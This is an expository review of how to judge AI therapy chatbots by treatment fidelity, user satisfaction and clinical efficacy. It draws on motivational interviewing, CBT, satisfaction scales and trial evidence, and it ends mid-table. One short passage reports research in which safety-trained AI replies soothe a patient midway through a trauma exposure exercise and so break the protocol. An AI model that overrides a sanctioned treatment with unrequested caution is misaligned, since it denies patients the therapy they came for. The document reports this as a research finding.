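# Treatment fidelity and user acceptability as measures of quality in AI-delivered psychotherapy

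## Therapy chatbots and three ways to judge their quality

A therapy chatbot is a computer program that converses with a person, usually in text, to deliver psychological treatment. The idea goes back to ELIZA, a 1966 program that picked keywords out of what a user typed and turned them into questions. Users found it comforting and empathetic although it did not understand the text, according to *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* (2026). For decades afterwards, developers wrote chatbots as scripts. Most new tools now run on large language models, and Woebot, which many people regard as the first therapy chatbot, shut down its app in 2025, according to *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health*. In surveys in Germany, the UK and the US, roughly 25% to 50% of respondents used general-purpose chatbots for their mental health,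 though some of those surveys sampled only people who already used chatbots.

A woman who has about 20 drinks a week and wants to cut down might download a chatbot that advertises motivational interviewing. She might talk to it most evenings for a month, find it kind and easy to use, and give it five stars, but still have about 20 drinks a week six months later.

She liked the chatbot, which is evidence of its acceptability, or how agreeable or satisfactory users find a treatment, usually judged from their own ratings. Nobody knows whether she received the therapy the chatbot claimed to deliver, because nobody has read the conversations. Reading them would help assess treatment fidelity (also called treatment integrity), the degree to which the delivery of a treatment follows what its therapeutic model prescribes. She apparently did not improve, although without the chatbot she might be at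 25 drinks by now. One person's drinking cannot establish efficacy, which is whether a treatment causes better outcomes than a comparison condition in a controlled trial.

The case is invented, but *Effectiveness, Cost-effectiveness, and Cost-Utility of a Digital Alcohol Moderation Intervention* reports similar results from a trial of MyCourse, a digital programme (not a chatbot) for cancer survivors who wanted to drink less. Among 103 participants, those with access to MyCourse were far more satisfied than the control group, with a difference of 0.81 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which is large by the usual conventions. At six months, weekly drinking had fallen by 38% in the MyCourse group and 33% in the control group. The estimated difference was 2.1 drinks a week in the programme's favour, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.6 fewer to 3.1 more. The trial therefore did not show that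 MyCourse reduced drinking more than the control condition did, though a modest benefit remains possible.

Satisfaction and benefit can also occur together. *The Effectiveness of a Web-Based Self-Help Program to Reduce Alcohol Use* reports a trial in four low- and middle-income countries in which the treated group was more satisfied than the comparison group and also reduced its drinking more, by an average of 24.7 standard drinks against 15.4 (d = 0.28). However, both trials compare whole groups, so they don't show whether the more satisfied people within the treated group drank less than the others. A star rating could stand in for benefit only if they did.

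Fidelity and user liking can also diverge. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) describes replies that are fluent and empathetic but break the treatment protocol. Its main example is prolonged exposure, a trauma therapy in which the patient deliberately revisits the memory. A reply that calms the patient halfway through is warm, but it interrupts the exercise that is meant to treat the trauma.

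### How a language model comes to act as a therapist

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next word in a sequence. The models used in chatbots are then trained further to follow instructions written in ordinary language. To make one act as a therapist, a developer writes a prompt, which is text that the chatbot software gives the model before each reply. The prompt that Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2026) wrote for *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* is several pages long. It assigns the role of a psychotherapist, defines the key terms, lists the attitudes, stages and skills of the therapy, describes the signs of a session that is going well, and gives a description of the client and the transcript so far. The model then writes one therapist utterance. A live chatbot shows that utterance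 to the user, adds the user's answer to the transcript, and runs the model again.

So the therapy comes from the prompt and from whatever the model learned about therapy during training. In *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built counsellors for smokers from a single model, GPT-5.2. They used one prompt to make it listen reflectively and draw out the client's own reasons to quit. They used another to make it persuade and confront the client, which is roughly the opposite treatment.

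Older chatbots chose their replies by "if–then" rules, which *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* (2026) contrasts with LLMs. A clinician could check the fidelity of such a chatbot by reading every line of its script before any patient saw it. An LLM composes each reply during the conversation, so the only way to check its fidelity is to collect conversations and score them.

### Motivational interviewing and cognitive behavioural therapy

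Motivational interviewing (MI) is a collaborative counselling style that draws out a person's own reasons for changing a behaviour. Counsellors use it widely for alcohol, tobacco and other drugs. MI starts from ambivalence, since people who drink too much often know the risks but also have reasons to go on drinking. *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Substance Use Disorder Treatment* (2019), a manual from SAMHSA, the US government's agency for substance abuse and mental health, treats this ambivalence as a normal part of changing and warns counsellors against reading it as denial. If the counsellor argues for change, the client tends to argue against it.

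Change talk is what clients say in favour of changing, and sustain talk is what they say in favour of staying the same. Suppose the woman from the opening example writes, "I need to cut down, I was no use to the kids on Saturday. But wine is the only way I switch off after work." Her first sentence is change talk and her second is sustain talk. An MI counsellor might answer, "Wine is how you switch off after work, and it's taking away mornings with your children. What would a good Saturday look like?" The counsellor's first sentence is a reflection, which restates what the client has said or seems to mean. The second is an open question, which she cannot answer with a yes or no. If she replies, "I'd get up with them. I could probably leave it alone on Fridays," she has produced more change talk without the counsellor giving her any reasons to drink less.

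A reflection can be simple, repeating or rephrasing what the client said, or complex, guessing at the meaning or feeling underneath. In SAMHSA's example of a complex reflection, the counsellor tells a client who drinks out of loneliness, "You drink because it is hard for you to make friends." If the guess is wrong, the client corrects it and the counsellor tries again. SAMHSA recommends two or more reflections for every open question.

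Some change talk is preparatory, expressing desire, ability, reason or need ("I could stop on Fridays"). Statements of commitment, activation and steps already taken ("I poured the last bottle away") are closer to action. Zhu and colleagues built this order into their test by having simulated smokers refuse to discuss next steps until the counsellor has drawn out both sides of the ambivalence and then a surplus of change talk.

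A chatbot could also answer the same message with a friendly paragraph on safe drinking limits and five tips for unwinding without alcohol. Many users would welcome this, but it is unsolicited advice. *Understanding Motivational Interviewing* (2019), a short guide for practitioners, lists such advice among the things an MI clinician refrains from, along with confronting and warning.

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) would handle the conversation differently. Aaron Beck developed this structured therapy in the 1960s to work on unhelpful thoughts and behaviours (StatPearls, 2026). Most of the purpose-built generative chatbots in *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbot Interventions*, a review of 21 studies, draw on it. A CBT therapist might treat "wine is the only way I switch off" as a claim to test, and ask the client to spend two evenings walking instead and write down how tense she feels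 at bedtime. Such homework is central to CBT, which aims to teach patients to be their own therapists, according to the American Psychological Association's handout *What is Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* (2017). A chatbot could deliver CBT well and still have low fidelity to MI, so a fidelity score always refers to a particular therapy.

### Reading a trial and a correlation

In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly assign participants to the treatment or to a control group. With enough participants, the groups are alike on average in everything except the treatment, including things nobody thought to measure, so a later difference beyond what chance would produce is caused by the treatment. In the MyCourse trial, drinking fell by 38% among people who used the programme and by 33% in the control group. Without the control group, the whole 38% drop would have been credited to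 the programme. People often join alcohol studies when their drinking is at its worst, or when they have already decided to do something about it, and many would cut down anyway.

A trial's result also depends on the comparison. Comparing an MI chatbot with a waiting list tests whether the chatbot is better than nothing. If the comparison is instead a chatbot that argues with its users, the trial tests whether the MI style is better than arguing, and the MI chatbot could do better than the arguing one without helping anyone.

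Trials measure differences between groups. To answer questions such as whether higher ratings go with more improvement, researchers use a correlation, written r, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear association. Squaring r gives the share of variance (the spread of scores around their average) that the two measures have in common, so r = 0.10 means 1% and r = 0.30 means 9%.

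A correlation is easier to picture as the number of users, out of every 100 in the top half for ratings, who are also in the top half for improvement. If ratings were unrelated to improvement, that number would be 50. If both measures follow a bell curve, it is about 53 at r = 0.10 and about 60 at r = 0.30. A correlation of 0.30 could help someone compare many chatbots on average scores, but one user's five-star rating would still be very weak evidence that the user got better. A correlation also doesn't show which measure affects the other, since people may rate a chatbot highly because they have improved.

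### What studies of MI chatbots have measured

Karve, Calpey and colleagues (2025), in *New Doc on the Block*, searched five databases for empirical studies of AI systems that deliver motivational interviewing (MI). They found 15 studies, published between 2018 and early 2025. Nine of the systems were rule-based and four used LLMs, so most of this evidence is about a kind of chatbot that developers have since largely moved away from.

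The text of the review reports favourable feasibility and acceptability results in all 15 studies, but its abstract reports them in 13, and Karve and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. Users liked the chatbots' judgement-free tone and availability at any hour, though some missed human warmth. By either count, nearly every system passed, from a simple script to GPT-4, so these measures can do little to distinguish good systems from bad ones.

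Only six of the 15 studies checked fidelity at all. Two of the six relied on users' reports, in one case through a questionnaire on which clients judge how closely their counsellor followed motivational interviewing (MI). Such reports are closer to acceptability ratings than to an independent assessment of what the chatbot wrote. Experts examined the output in the other four studies, but two of these rated individual replies without running a full session. In one of those two, 88% of GPT-4's reflections met the MI criteria.

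Evidence of benefit was thinner still. Three of the 15 studies were randomised trials, and they compared an MI chatbot with a neutral or a confrontational one. Karve and colleagues credit three studies with significant changes in behaviour:

- A study of Woebot with 101 adults found less craving and less substance use afterwards, but had no comparison group.
- A randomised trial with 172 smokers found a stronger intention to quit, which is not quitting.
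- A prototype with 11 participants brought more requests for help with stopping smoking, according to the review's text, although its tables describe that study as one on fitness and nutrition.

None of these is a controlled demonstration that anybody smoked, drank or used less, and no study in the review measured long-term behaviour.

The review's summary table lists six studies that checked fidelity and three that reported a behavioural outcome, but none that did both. The 15 studies therefore contain no data on how fidelity relates to benefit in MI chatbots.

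The pattern extends beyond MI. *A Scoping Review of Generative AI in Mental Health Support*, which covers work up to July 2025, found 36 studies in which human participants interacted with an LLM in the client's role. Of these, 23 measured user experience and 12 measured clinical outcomes; 26 had no control group, and the median study had 42 participants. Suhas and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Hua and colleagues in which half of the studies of rule-based chatbots tested clinical efficacy, compared with 16% of those of LLM chatbots. Some of that gap is probably because LLM chatbots are new and trials take years.

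Results for substance use appear better, but they combine different kinds of outcomes. *A systematic review of chatbot-assisted interventions for substance use* (2024) covers 28 studies, 13 of which tested effectiveness with an experimental or quasi-experimental design. All 13 reported a significant effect. The outcomes ranged from changes in motivation or confidence to abstinence confirmed by a biochemical test, and only the latter kind directly measures whether users changed their behavior. On the biochemical test, 26% of the chatbot group had stopped smoking, compared with 18.8% of the controls.

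### The argument for measuring fidelity first

Jha and colleagues, who are mostly addiction specialists at a teaching hospital in Bengaluru, object to the order in which this research has proceeded. Most studies pick an LLM, deploy it as an MI counsellor and measure satisfaction or effectiveness, which takes for granted that the model can do MI at all. They propose to measure fidelity first. Set out in steps, with the last one implicit in their paper, the argument has six premises:

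1. A therapist's MI-adherent behaviour causes clients to produce more change talk.
2. Change talk predicts clinical improvement.
3. Treatment fidelity therefore goes together with efficacy.
4. Users' acceptability ratings, though important, need not track either fidelity or clinical improvement.
5. A study of effectiveness that does not measure fidelity cannot tell us what actually worked.
6. What holds between human therapists and their clients also holds when an LLM takes the therapist's part.

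Jha and colleagues conclude that measuring fidelity is the first step in evaluating a therapy chatbot. They base the causal chain in premises 1 and 2 on a 2014 meta-analysis by Magill and colleagues, which pooled studies of human counsellors. Jha and colleagues began by scoring ten LLMs with the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI), the standard rating system for MI fidelity, and found most of them fair to good. In their plan, trials with patients come later.

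## What satisfaction ratings measure in psychotherapy

Clinics were asking clients to rate their therapy long before language-model chatbots existed, so decades of data bear on premise 4 of the argument, that acceptability ratings need not track clinical improvement. In those data, how closely ratings track improvement depends a good deal on what clients rate, when they rate it, and whether anyone else measures their improvement.

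### Acceptability and its neighbours

Sekhon, Cartwright and Francis (2017), in *Acceptability of healthcare interventions*, examined 43 systematic reviews of treatment acceptability and found that none explicitly defined the term. Twenty-three of the reviews relied on behaviour, such as how many patients dropped out. Dropout alone is a poor measure of acceptability, since a patient may leave because the treatment is tiresome or because it has already worked.

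Sekhon and colleagues define acceptability as how appropriate the people who receive or deliver a treatment consider it, based on what they think and feel about it. They divide acceptability into seven parts. For the woman in the opening example, these are how she feels about talking to a chatbot, how much effort it takes, whether it fits her values, whether she understands how it is meant to work, what she gives up to do it, how confident she is that she can do her part, and whether she thinks it is effective. Only the last part concerns the treatment's benefit, as she perceives it.

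Satisfaction is a person's judgment of a treatment they have already received. Someone could find the idea of a chatbot acceptable before downloading it, but could be satisfied with it only after using it. Several other measures are also closely related to acceptability, and studies sometimes use one in place of another.

| Measure | What it covers | What it might look like in her case |
|---|---|---|
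| Usability | How easily a person can operate the software | She never gets lost in the app |
| Perceived empathy | How well the client feels understood | She feels that the replies grasp why she drinks |
| Working alliance | Agreement on goals and tasks, and the bond, between client and therapist | She thinks dry Fridays are the right goal and the exercises suit it |
| Engagement | How much the person uses the treatment | She chats on 25 evenings out of 30 |
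| Perceived improvement | The client's own judgement of how much has changed | She believes she drinks less |
| Measured improvement | The difference between scores taken before and after | Her diary has 20 drinks a week before and 20 after |

A good result in one row doesn't guarantee a good result in the next. She might chat every evening because she is still drinking and still feels bad about it. But a treatment can't help people who refuse or abandon it, which is why Sekhon and colleagues call acceptability necessary but not sufficient for effectiveness.

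### The Client Satisfaction Questionnaire

The most widely used satisfaction scale in mental health services is the Client Satisfaction Questionnaire (CSQ-8), according to McGrath, El-Vecih and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric and qualitative assessment of the Client Satisfaction Questionnaire-8 (CSQ-8)*. It has eight items, each with four possible answers and no neutral one. Four of the items show its range:

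- "How would you rate the quality of service you received?" The answers run from poor (1) to excellent (4).
- "To what extent has our program met your needs?" The answers run from none of them (1) to almost all of them (4).
- "Have the services you received helped you to deal more effectively with your problems?" The lowest answer is that they seemed to make things worse, and the highest is that they helped a great deal.
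- "If you were to seek help again, would you come back to our program?"

The eight CSQ-8 answers add up to a total between 8 and 32. A client who picks the highest answer six times and the second-highest twice scores 30. The item on dealing with problems measures perceived improvement, so the total is partly the client's own report of outcome. Some correlation between satisfaction and self-reported outcome is therefore built into the scale.

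Most patients give satisfaction ratings near the top of the scale. *From Goals to Gains* (Iovoli, Rieger and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 3.76 out of 4 per item among 645 outpatients who had CBT at a German university clinic. That is about 30 of the 32 points, so a much better clinic could hardly have scored higher. This ceiling effect also weakens correlations between satisfaction and improvement, because a scale on which nearly everyone gets the same score cannot distinguish patients who improved from those who did not.

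McGrath and colleagues gave the CSQ-8 by telephone to 337 people who were using psychosocial support services in north-west Syria during the civil war, and asked them to explain some of their answers. The average score was 27.5. Of the 46 people with the lowest scores, 45 said they would still come back. Some had nowhere else to go, and others valued being listened to. One man had learned breathing exercises and problem-solving, and felt all right after the sessions, but the improvement didn't last. He said he would return because the counsellor was respectful and tried hard.

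### How an ineffective treatment can earn high ratings

Even if a chatbot for drinkers has no effect on drinking, its users may still rate it highly, and many of them may actually be drinking less for other reasons.

Drinking can fall considerably without the treatment being tested, as it did in the MyCourse control group, and depressive episodes often lift within months. People who are using a chatbot when they improve will probably give it some of the credit.

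A related effect, regression to the mean, can improve scores without any recovery, because symptoms fluctuate. People tend to seek help after a bad spell, and an unusually bad spell is usually followed by a more ordinary one. If scores have the same spread on both occasions, the expected later score is the group's mean plus r times the starting score's distance from that mean, where r is the correlation between the two occasions. Suppose a population of drinkers averages 15 drinks a week, with a correlation of 0.6 between one month and the next. A month later, those who signed up at 25 drinks a week should average 15 + 0.6 × (25 − 15) = 21, or four fewer with no treatment.

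Satisfaction ratings are hard to validate by correlating them with improvement. Users who improve for reasons unrelated to the chatbot will tend to be the most satisfied with it, so satisfaction and improvement will correlate even if the chatbot had no effect. Such a correlation shows only that users can tell whether they have improved.

Expectations also affect ratings. *Customer Satisfaction and Self-Reported Treatment Outcomes Among Psychiatric Inpatients* (Holcomb, Parker and colleagues, 1998) cites earlier research linking patients' satisfaction with health services to how much improvement they had expected. Low expectations can raise ratings too, as in Syria, where several clients thought no counsellor could do much about war and poverty and were grateful for the effort.

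Gratitude can distort ratings even when expectations are ordinary. In a letter titled *Consumer Satisfaction*, Salzer (1998) describes a "thank-you-very-much" factor, in which clients who appreciate what a service did for them may rate everything highly, including their own recovery.

Finally, most surveys reach only people who are still using the product. Suppose 200 people start using the ineffective chatbot and 80 are still using it two months later, when the developer sends out a survey. Sixty give it five stars and 20 give it three, for an average of 4.5. That average excludes the 120 people who had already stopped using it.

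| | Stayed and answered | Left early | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Average rating out of 5 | 4.5 | 2.5, had anyone asked | 3.3 |
| Users who cut down | 32 (40%) | 18 (15%) | 50 (25%) |

The developer sees an average rating of 4.5 stars and 40% of respondents drinking less. Among everyone who started, the average is 3.3 stars and 25% are drinking less, the same percentage as in a control group without the chatbot. Suppose an update makes the chatbot so annoying that the 20 users who gave three stars also leave before the survey. The average among the remaining 60 rises to 5 stars, although the chatbot has got worse.

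### Who reports the improvement

Holcomb and colleagues argued in 1998 that satisfaction is a valid measure of outcome. They studied 81 patients on a psychiatric ward of a Veterans Affairs hospital in the US Midwest. The patients filled in a questionnaire about their quality of life, symptoms and functioning at admission and at discharge, after an average stay of two weeks. At discharge they also rated their satisfaction on nine items. Patients who reported larger gains were more satisfied. These gains, the admission score, having a job, and diagnoses of post-traumatic stress disorder or personality disorder together accounted for 45% of the variance in satisfaction.

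The link between reported gains and satisfaction is partly circular, since one of the satisfaction items was "I feel better after receiving treatment." But patients who reported larger gains were also more satisfied with the staff and the ward, and those items were about matters such as privacy.

Salzer objected in *Psychiatric Services*, which had published the study, that the patients had supplied both sets of scores in the correlation. A patient in a good mood at discharge may report few symptoms and praise the ward on the same form. This is called shared method variance, the part of a correlation that comes from measuring two things in the same way, and it can be large. If mood on the day accounted for 30% of the variance in each set of scores, and the two sets had nothing else in common, the scores would still correlate at 0.30.

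Ratings can agree partly because the same person made them, and collecting ratings from several people makes it possible to correct for this. Lambert, Salzer and Bickman (1998), in *Clinical Outcome, Consumer Satisfaction, and Ad Hoc Ratings of Improvement*, did this for 199 adolescents in treatment. They collected reports from more than one informant on satisfaction, perceived improvement, and symptoms and functioning before and after treatment. They then fitted a statistical model that separates the effect of who made a report from the effect of what it was about. Satisfaction was unrelated to measured change. Parents' ratings of their child's improvement were closer to satisfaction than to measured change, so even when asked directly about improvement, parents gave something like a satisfaction rating.

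That is the strongest evidence in this literature for separating satisfaction from benefit, but it has limits. Adolescents are often in therapy because their parents chose it, so their satisfaction may work differently from that of an adult who seeks help for drinking. With 199 participants, a weak correlation of about 0.1 could also easily go undetected.

Holcomb's group (1998), in a reply also titled *Consumer Satisfaction*, answered that not all of their measures came from patients. Hospital staff had made the diagnoses, and two clinicians who did not know the patients' ratings had used the charts to sort 24 of 29 very satisfied or very dissatisfied patients correctly. This does not answer the objection, because the study still had no measure of improvement from anyone other than the patient. A diagnosis describes a patient's condition, not how much treatment has changed it, and the clinicians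 were judging satisfaction rather than improvement.

The reply is stronger on a different point. Holcomb's group accused Salzer of assuming that patients do not know what good treatment is, and said that services should meet patients' needs as well as satisfy experts. Salzer also wanted patients to have influence, but through seats on boards, public meetings and services run by patients themselves. Salzer thought a satisfaction survey could let managers feel they had consulted patients while ineffective services kept their funding.

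Larger studies since then have also found that more satisfied clients report better outcomes at the same time. Pedersen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring patient satisfaction with four items*, gave a short form of the CSQ to 467 outpatients in Trondheim, Norway, at the end of treatment. Satisfaction correlated at 0.46 with the fall in symptoms since the start and at 0.53 with functioning at the end. A correlation of 0.46 means that of every 100 clients in the top half for satisfaction, about 65 are in the top half for improvement. In the German clinic, Iovoli and colleagues found a weaker correlation of −0.30 between satisfaction and symptoms at the end (the more satisfied had fewer symptoms). This figure stays about the same after adjusting for symptom severity at the start, as calculated here from their published correlations.

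Satisfied clients tend to report that they have improved, and the correlation was fairly strong in the Norwegian study. But clients rated both their satisfaction and their improvement themselves, neither study compared them with untreated people, and the Norwegian sample includes only patients who answered the questionnaires after treatment. The correlations are compatible with effective therapy, but also with clients recovering on their own and reporting satisfaction because they felt better.

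### When researchers check ratings against other records

Satisfaction ratings would be more useful if they predicted how patients were doing months later. Carlson and Gabriel (2001), in *Patient Satisfaction, Use of Services, and One-Year Outcomes*, tested this with 502 adults starting publicly funded treatment for substance abuse in Oregon and Washington State. Interviewers asked about satisfaction at six months and substance use at one year. Patients who strongly agreed that the services had been helpful, or that they had been easy to get, had more than twice the odds of abstinence of those with low satisfaction, after adjustment for abstinence and other characteristics at the start. Doubling the odds does not double the percentage who are abstinent; if 40% of the dissatisfied patients were abstinent, doubled odds would mean 57% of the satisfied ones were.

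This is real evidence that a satisfaction rating can predict later behaviour, and the behaviour in question is the one that an alcohol chatbot would aim to change. There are three reasons for caution:

- Satisfaction predicted neither psychiatric symptoms nor employment at one year, and ratings of overall satisfaction did not significantly predict abstinence.
- Most of the patients (79%) had finished treatment before the six-month interview. Somebody who was already sober by then had good reason to call the treatment helpful, and was also likely to be sober six months later. The analysis adjusted for abstinence at admission but not at six months.
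- Only 310 of the 502 patients, or 62%, had complete data. Carlson and Gabriel acknowledge that those who dropped out may have been less satisfied.

Satisfied patients had also received about 20 more hours of therapy than dissatisfied ones. Perhaps people who like a treatment stay longer and benefit from the extra hours, in which case satisfaction contributes to recovery. But the study cannot rule out that recovery leads people both to stay longer and to report being satisfied.

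The American magazine *Consumer Reports* used ratings to judge how well psychotherapy works. Its 1994 annual survey asked subscribers about their experience of mental health care, and the magazine published the results in November 1995. About 4,000 of those who replied had sought help from a professional, a family doctor or a self-help group. *The Effectiveness of Psychotherapy* (Seligman, 1995) reports the magazine's conclusions that patients benefited very substantially and that long treatment did considerably better than short treatment. *Syzygy, Science, and Psychotherapy* (Howard, Krause and colleagues, 2001) recounts critics' objections that readers who felt they had benefited were more likely to answer and that the survey relied on respondents' memories.

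Nielsen and colleagues (2004) checked such memories against earlier records. They put the magazine's questions to 302 former clients of a counselling centre at least six weeks after treatment ended, and compared the answers with the clients' scores on a 45-item outcome questionnaire completed at the time of treatment. The emotional change that clients remembered correlated strongly with the change in their scores but greatly exaggerated it. A correlation can be strong even when people consistently overestimate their improvement. If three clients improved by 0, 2 and 4 points but remember improving by 5, 7 and 9, the correlation is a perfect 1, although one of them did not improve at all. Ratings of this kind could help to rank clients by improvement, but they would greatly overstate how much therapy helps.

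The same data cast doubt on the magazine's claim about long treatment. Clients who had stayed in treatment longer were more satisfied, but they did not remember more emotional change, report that their problems were better resolved, or show more change on the outcome questionnaire.

One small trial allows a comparison between randomised groups, though it tested AI as a tool for human therapists. In *Effects of an Artificial Intelligence Platform for Behavioral Interventions*, Sadeh-Sharvit, Del Camp and colleagues (2023) randomised 47 adults with depression or anxiety to therapists who did or did not use the platform. The software transcribes sessions, gives therapists feedback on their use of evidence-based techniques and drafts their notes. After two months the patients' results were as follows.

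| | Therapists with the AI platform | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (out of 5) | 4.50 | 4.43 |
| Perceived helpfulness (out of 5) | 4.25 | 4.57 |
| Fall in depression score | 34% | 20% |
| Fall in anxiety score | 29% | 8% |
| Sessions attended | 5.24 | 3.14 |

Sadeh-Sharvit and colleagues conclude that therapy with the platform was more effective, but their tests of whether symptoms changed differently in the two groups were not statistically significant. Only 16 patients in each group supplied symptom scores, and the average depression scores at two months were 6.0 and 6.7 on a scale that runs to 27. Therapists chose which group to join, so those with the platform may have differed from the others in ways that matter. The authors' affiliations also include Eleos Health, which makes the software. The trial therefore can't establish whether the platform had no benefit or had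 one that the satisfaction ratings didn't reflect. The average satisfaction ratings in both groups were so close to 5 that they could hardly have shown a benefit anyway.

### Ratings of the working alliance

Clients' ratings of the working alliance have predicted outcome better than their satisfaction ratings have. On an alliance questionnaire, clients rate, for example, whether they and the therapist agree on what to work on and whether they respect each other. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) combined 295 independent samples with about 30,000 clients in face-to-face therapy. The alliance correlated with outcome at r = 0.278 (95% confidence interval 0.256 to 0.299). This corresponds to about 8% of the variance in outcome, and means that about 59 of every 100 clients in the top half for alliance are also in the top half for outcome.

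The correlation is modest, but it holds up against several of the objections to satisfaction ratings. Alliance ratings from the first five sessions still correlated with outcome at 0.22, compared with 0.30 for ratings from the last few. The correlation was also similar across types of outcome, at 0.25 when clients reported their own, 0.22 when independent observers judged them, and 0.23 for outcomes such as dropout, days of sobriety and readmission to hospital. It fell only from 0.25 to 0.22 in 66 studies that adjusted for differences such as how ill clients were or how quickly they improved, which may affect how well they get on with their therapists.

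None of this proves that a better alliance causes a better outcome, because researchers cannot randomly assign clients to a good or a bad relationship. However, Flückiger and colleagues cite studies that followed clients from session to session and found that changes in a client's alliance were associated with later changes in the same client's symptoms, as one would expect if the alliance helps.

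For substance use, the correlation between alliance and outcome is lower, at 0.14 across 29 samples. That is 2% of the variance, or 54 or 55 clients in 100 instead of 50. Many of those studies counted dropout as the outcome, and people leave addiction treatment for many reasons, so 0.14 may understate the link with drinking or drug use. Still, the alliance seems to be a weaker guide in the field where developers have used MI most. In a separate analysis of 23 samples of clients who had therapy by internet, email, video or phone, the correlation was 0.275, almost the same as face to face. Those studies show that an alliance formed at a distance can predict outcome, but they predate LLM chatbots, so they don't show whether an alliance with a language model does.

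Satisfaction might predict outcome through its overlap with the alliance. Among 115 of the Syrian clients who completed both questionnaires, McGrath and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 between satisfaction and the alliance. Satisfaction correlated more strongly with agreement on tasks (0.53) than with the emotional bond (0.29), so satisfied clients were distinguished more by finding the work sensible than by feeling close to the counsellor. If satisfaction predicted outcome only through this overlap, its expected correlation with outcome would be about 0.16 (0.56 multiplied by 0.28, the correlation between alliance and outcome). This is a rough calculation from two very different populations, but it suggests that a researcher who wants a client rating that predicts outcome should ask about the alliance early in therapy.

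### Results that symptom scales miss

The symptom scale, so far the standard for testing clients' ratings, can also be questioned. People go to therapy for reasons that a symptom checklist does not cover, and a client with unchanged symptoms may be satisfied because she got what she came for.

In a study by Iovoli and colleagues, each of 645 clients agreed on three to five goals with their therapist before treatment. Nearly all (620) had at least one goal about symptoms or problems. Many also had other kinds of goals: 434 had one about personal growth, such as more self-confidence, 387 about relationships, 230 about well-being, and 170 about existential concerns, such as a clearer sense of who they were. At the end of treatment, client and therapist rated how far each goal had been reached, from −3 to +3. Satisfaction correlated about equally with reaching symptom goals (0.34), relationship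 goals (0.33) and existential goals (0.34).

This is a good reason to listen to clients, but a weak argument for satisfaction scales. The goal ratings came at the end of treatment, like the satisfaction scores, so gratitude and mood could have raised both. If the worry is that symptom scales leave out what clients want, agreeing on goals at the start and scoring each one, as this clinic did, is more informative than inferring progress from a general rating. The woman who talks to a chatbot about her drinking may have wanted company in the evenings as much as fewer drinks. Five stars could mean that she got the company, but a developer that advertises the chatbot as a treatment for drinking has to establish whether she drinks less.

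## Whether users' ratings of therapy chatbots track clinical benefit

Studies of human therapy have mostly examined whether the more satisfied clients are also the ones who improve. A developer choosing between two versions of a chatbot needs to know whether the version that users like better also helps them more. The answer can be yes to one question and no to the other, as in this invented example with six depressed users.

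| | Plain chatbot | Charming chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Three users' ratings (out of 10) | 5, 6, 7 | 7, 8, 9 |
| Fall in their depression scores | 4, 6, 8 | 1, 3, 5 |
| Average rating | 6 | 8 |
| Average fall | 6 | 3 |

Among the users of each chatbot, every extra point of rating goes with exactly two extra points of improvement, so the correlation is 1. A clinician could use the ratings to find users who are doing badly. But the charming chatbot has the higher average rating and helps half as much, so a developer who went by average ratings would release the less effective one. Pooling all six users without recording which chatbot each had used would give a correlation of −0.06, and ratings would seem unrelated to improvement.

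The covariance of ratings and improvement, which is the average product of their deviations from their means, has the same sign as their correlation. It is always the sum of two parts, the covariance of the chatbots' average ratings and average improvement, and the average covariance among users of the same chatbot. The sign of one part cannot be inferred from the other part. Comparisons between chatbots or between trials therefore help answer the developer's question, while correlations among users of one chatbot help answer the clinician's.

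### Well-liked chatbots and average outcomes

The largest meta-analysis of relevant trials, *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026), pooled 29 randomised trials with 5,686 adults who had at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety. Sixteen of the chatbots followed fixed rules, and few if any of the others were modern LLM systems. At the end of treatment, depression had improved by 0.55 standard deviations more in the chatbot groups than in the control groups, which means the average chatbot user improved more than about 71% of the controls. The effect on anxiety was smaller, at 0.26. At later follow-ups, the effects had shrunk to 0.32 for depression and 0.19 for anxiety, and the anxiety result is compatible with no effect.

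Users were fairly satisfied. In five of the trials, their average rating was 3.72 out of 5, and in two others, 86% and 83% of users said they were satisfied. In two trials that used the CSQ-8, the average score was 25.9 out of 32, a little below the 27.5 McGrath and colleagues found in wartime Syria.

Gong and colleagues could not pool the ratings because the trials used different scales, and they did not test whether the better-liked chatbots had larger effects. Only nine trials measured satisfaction, so such a test would have had little chance of detecting a relationship. With nine trials, a correlation must exceed 0.67 to be statistically significant, and one that large is unlikely when most of the ratings fall in a narrow, favourable range.

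Five recent trials of generative chatbots give more detail on what users thought and what they gained:

- Therabot is a smartphone chatbot from Dartmouth College. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes its trial, published in *NEJM AI*, as the first of a generative therapy chatbot. The participants had depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder.
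- Amanda is GPT-4o with a prompt telling it to act as a relationship therapist. Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2025), in *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda*, compared one conversation with a set of short writing exercises, in which people described a recent conflict with their partner and then reconsidered it as a neutral outsider would.
- Limbic Care is a CBT app built around a chatbot. McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, compared it with a digital workbook that contained the same CBT course.
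- ChatMind delivers solution-focused therapy, which steers people towards small practical steps. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, compared it with ordinary ChatGPT and with no intervention.
- Rosie answers health questions from pregnant women and new mothers, and does not claim to deliver psychotherapy. Gallagher (2026), in *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit*, reports a trial in *JAMA Network Open* that compared it with a monthly children's book club.

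| Chatbot | Compared with | People | Users' response | Change in symptoms or distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
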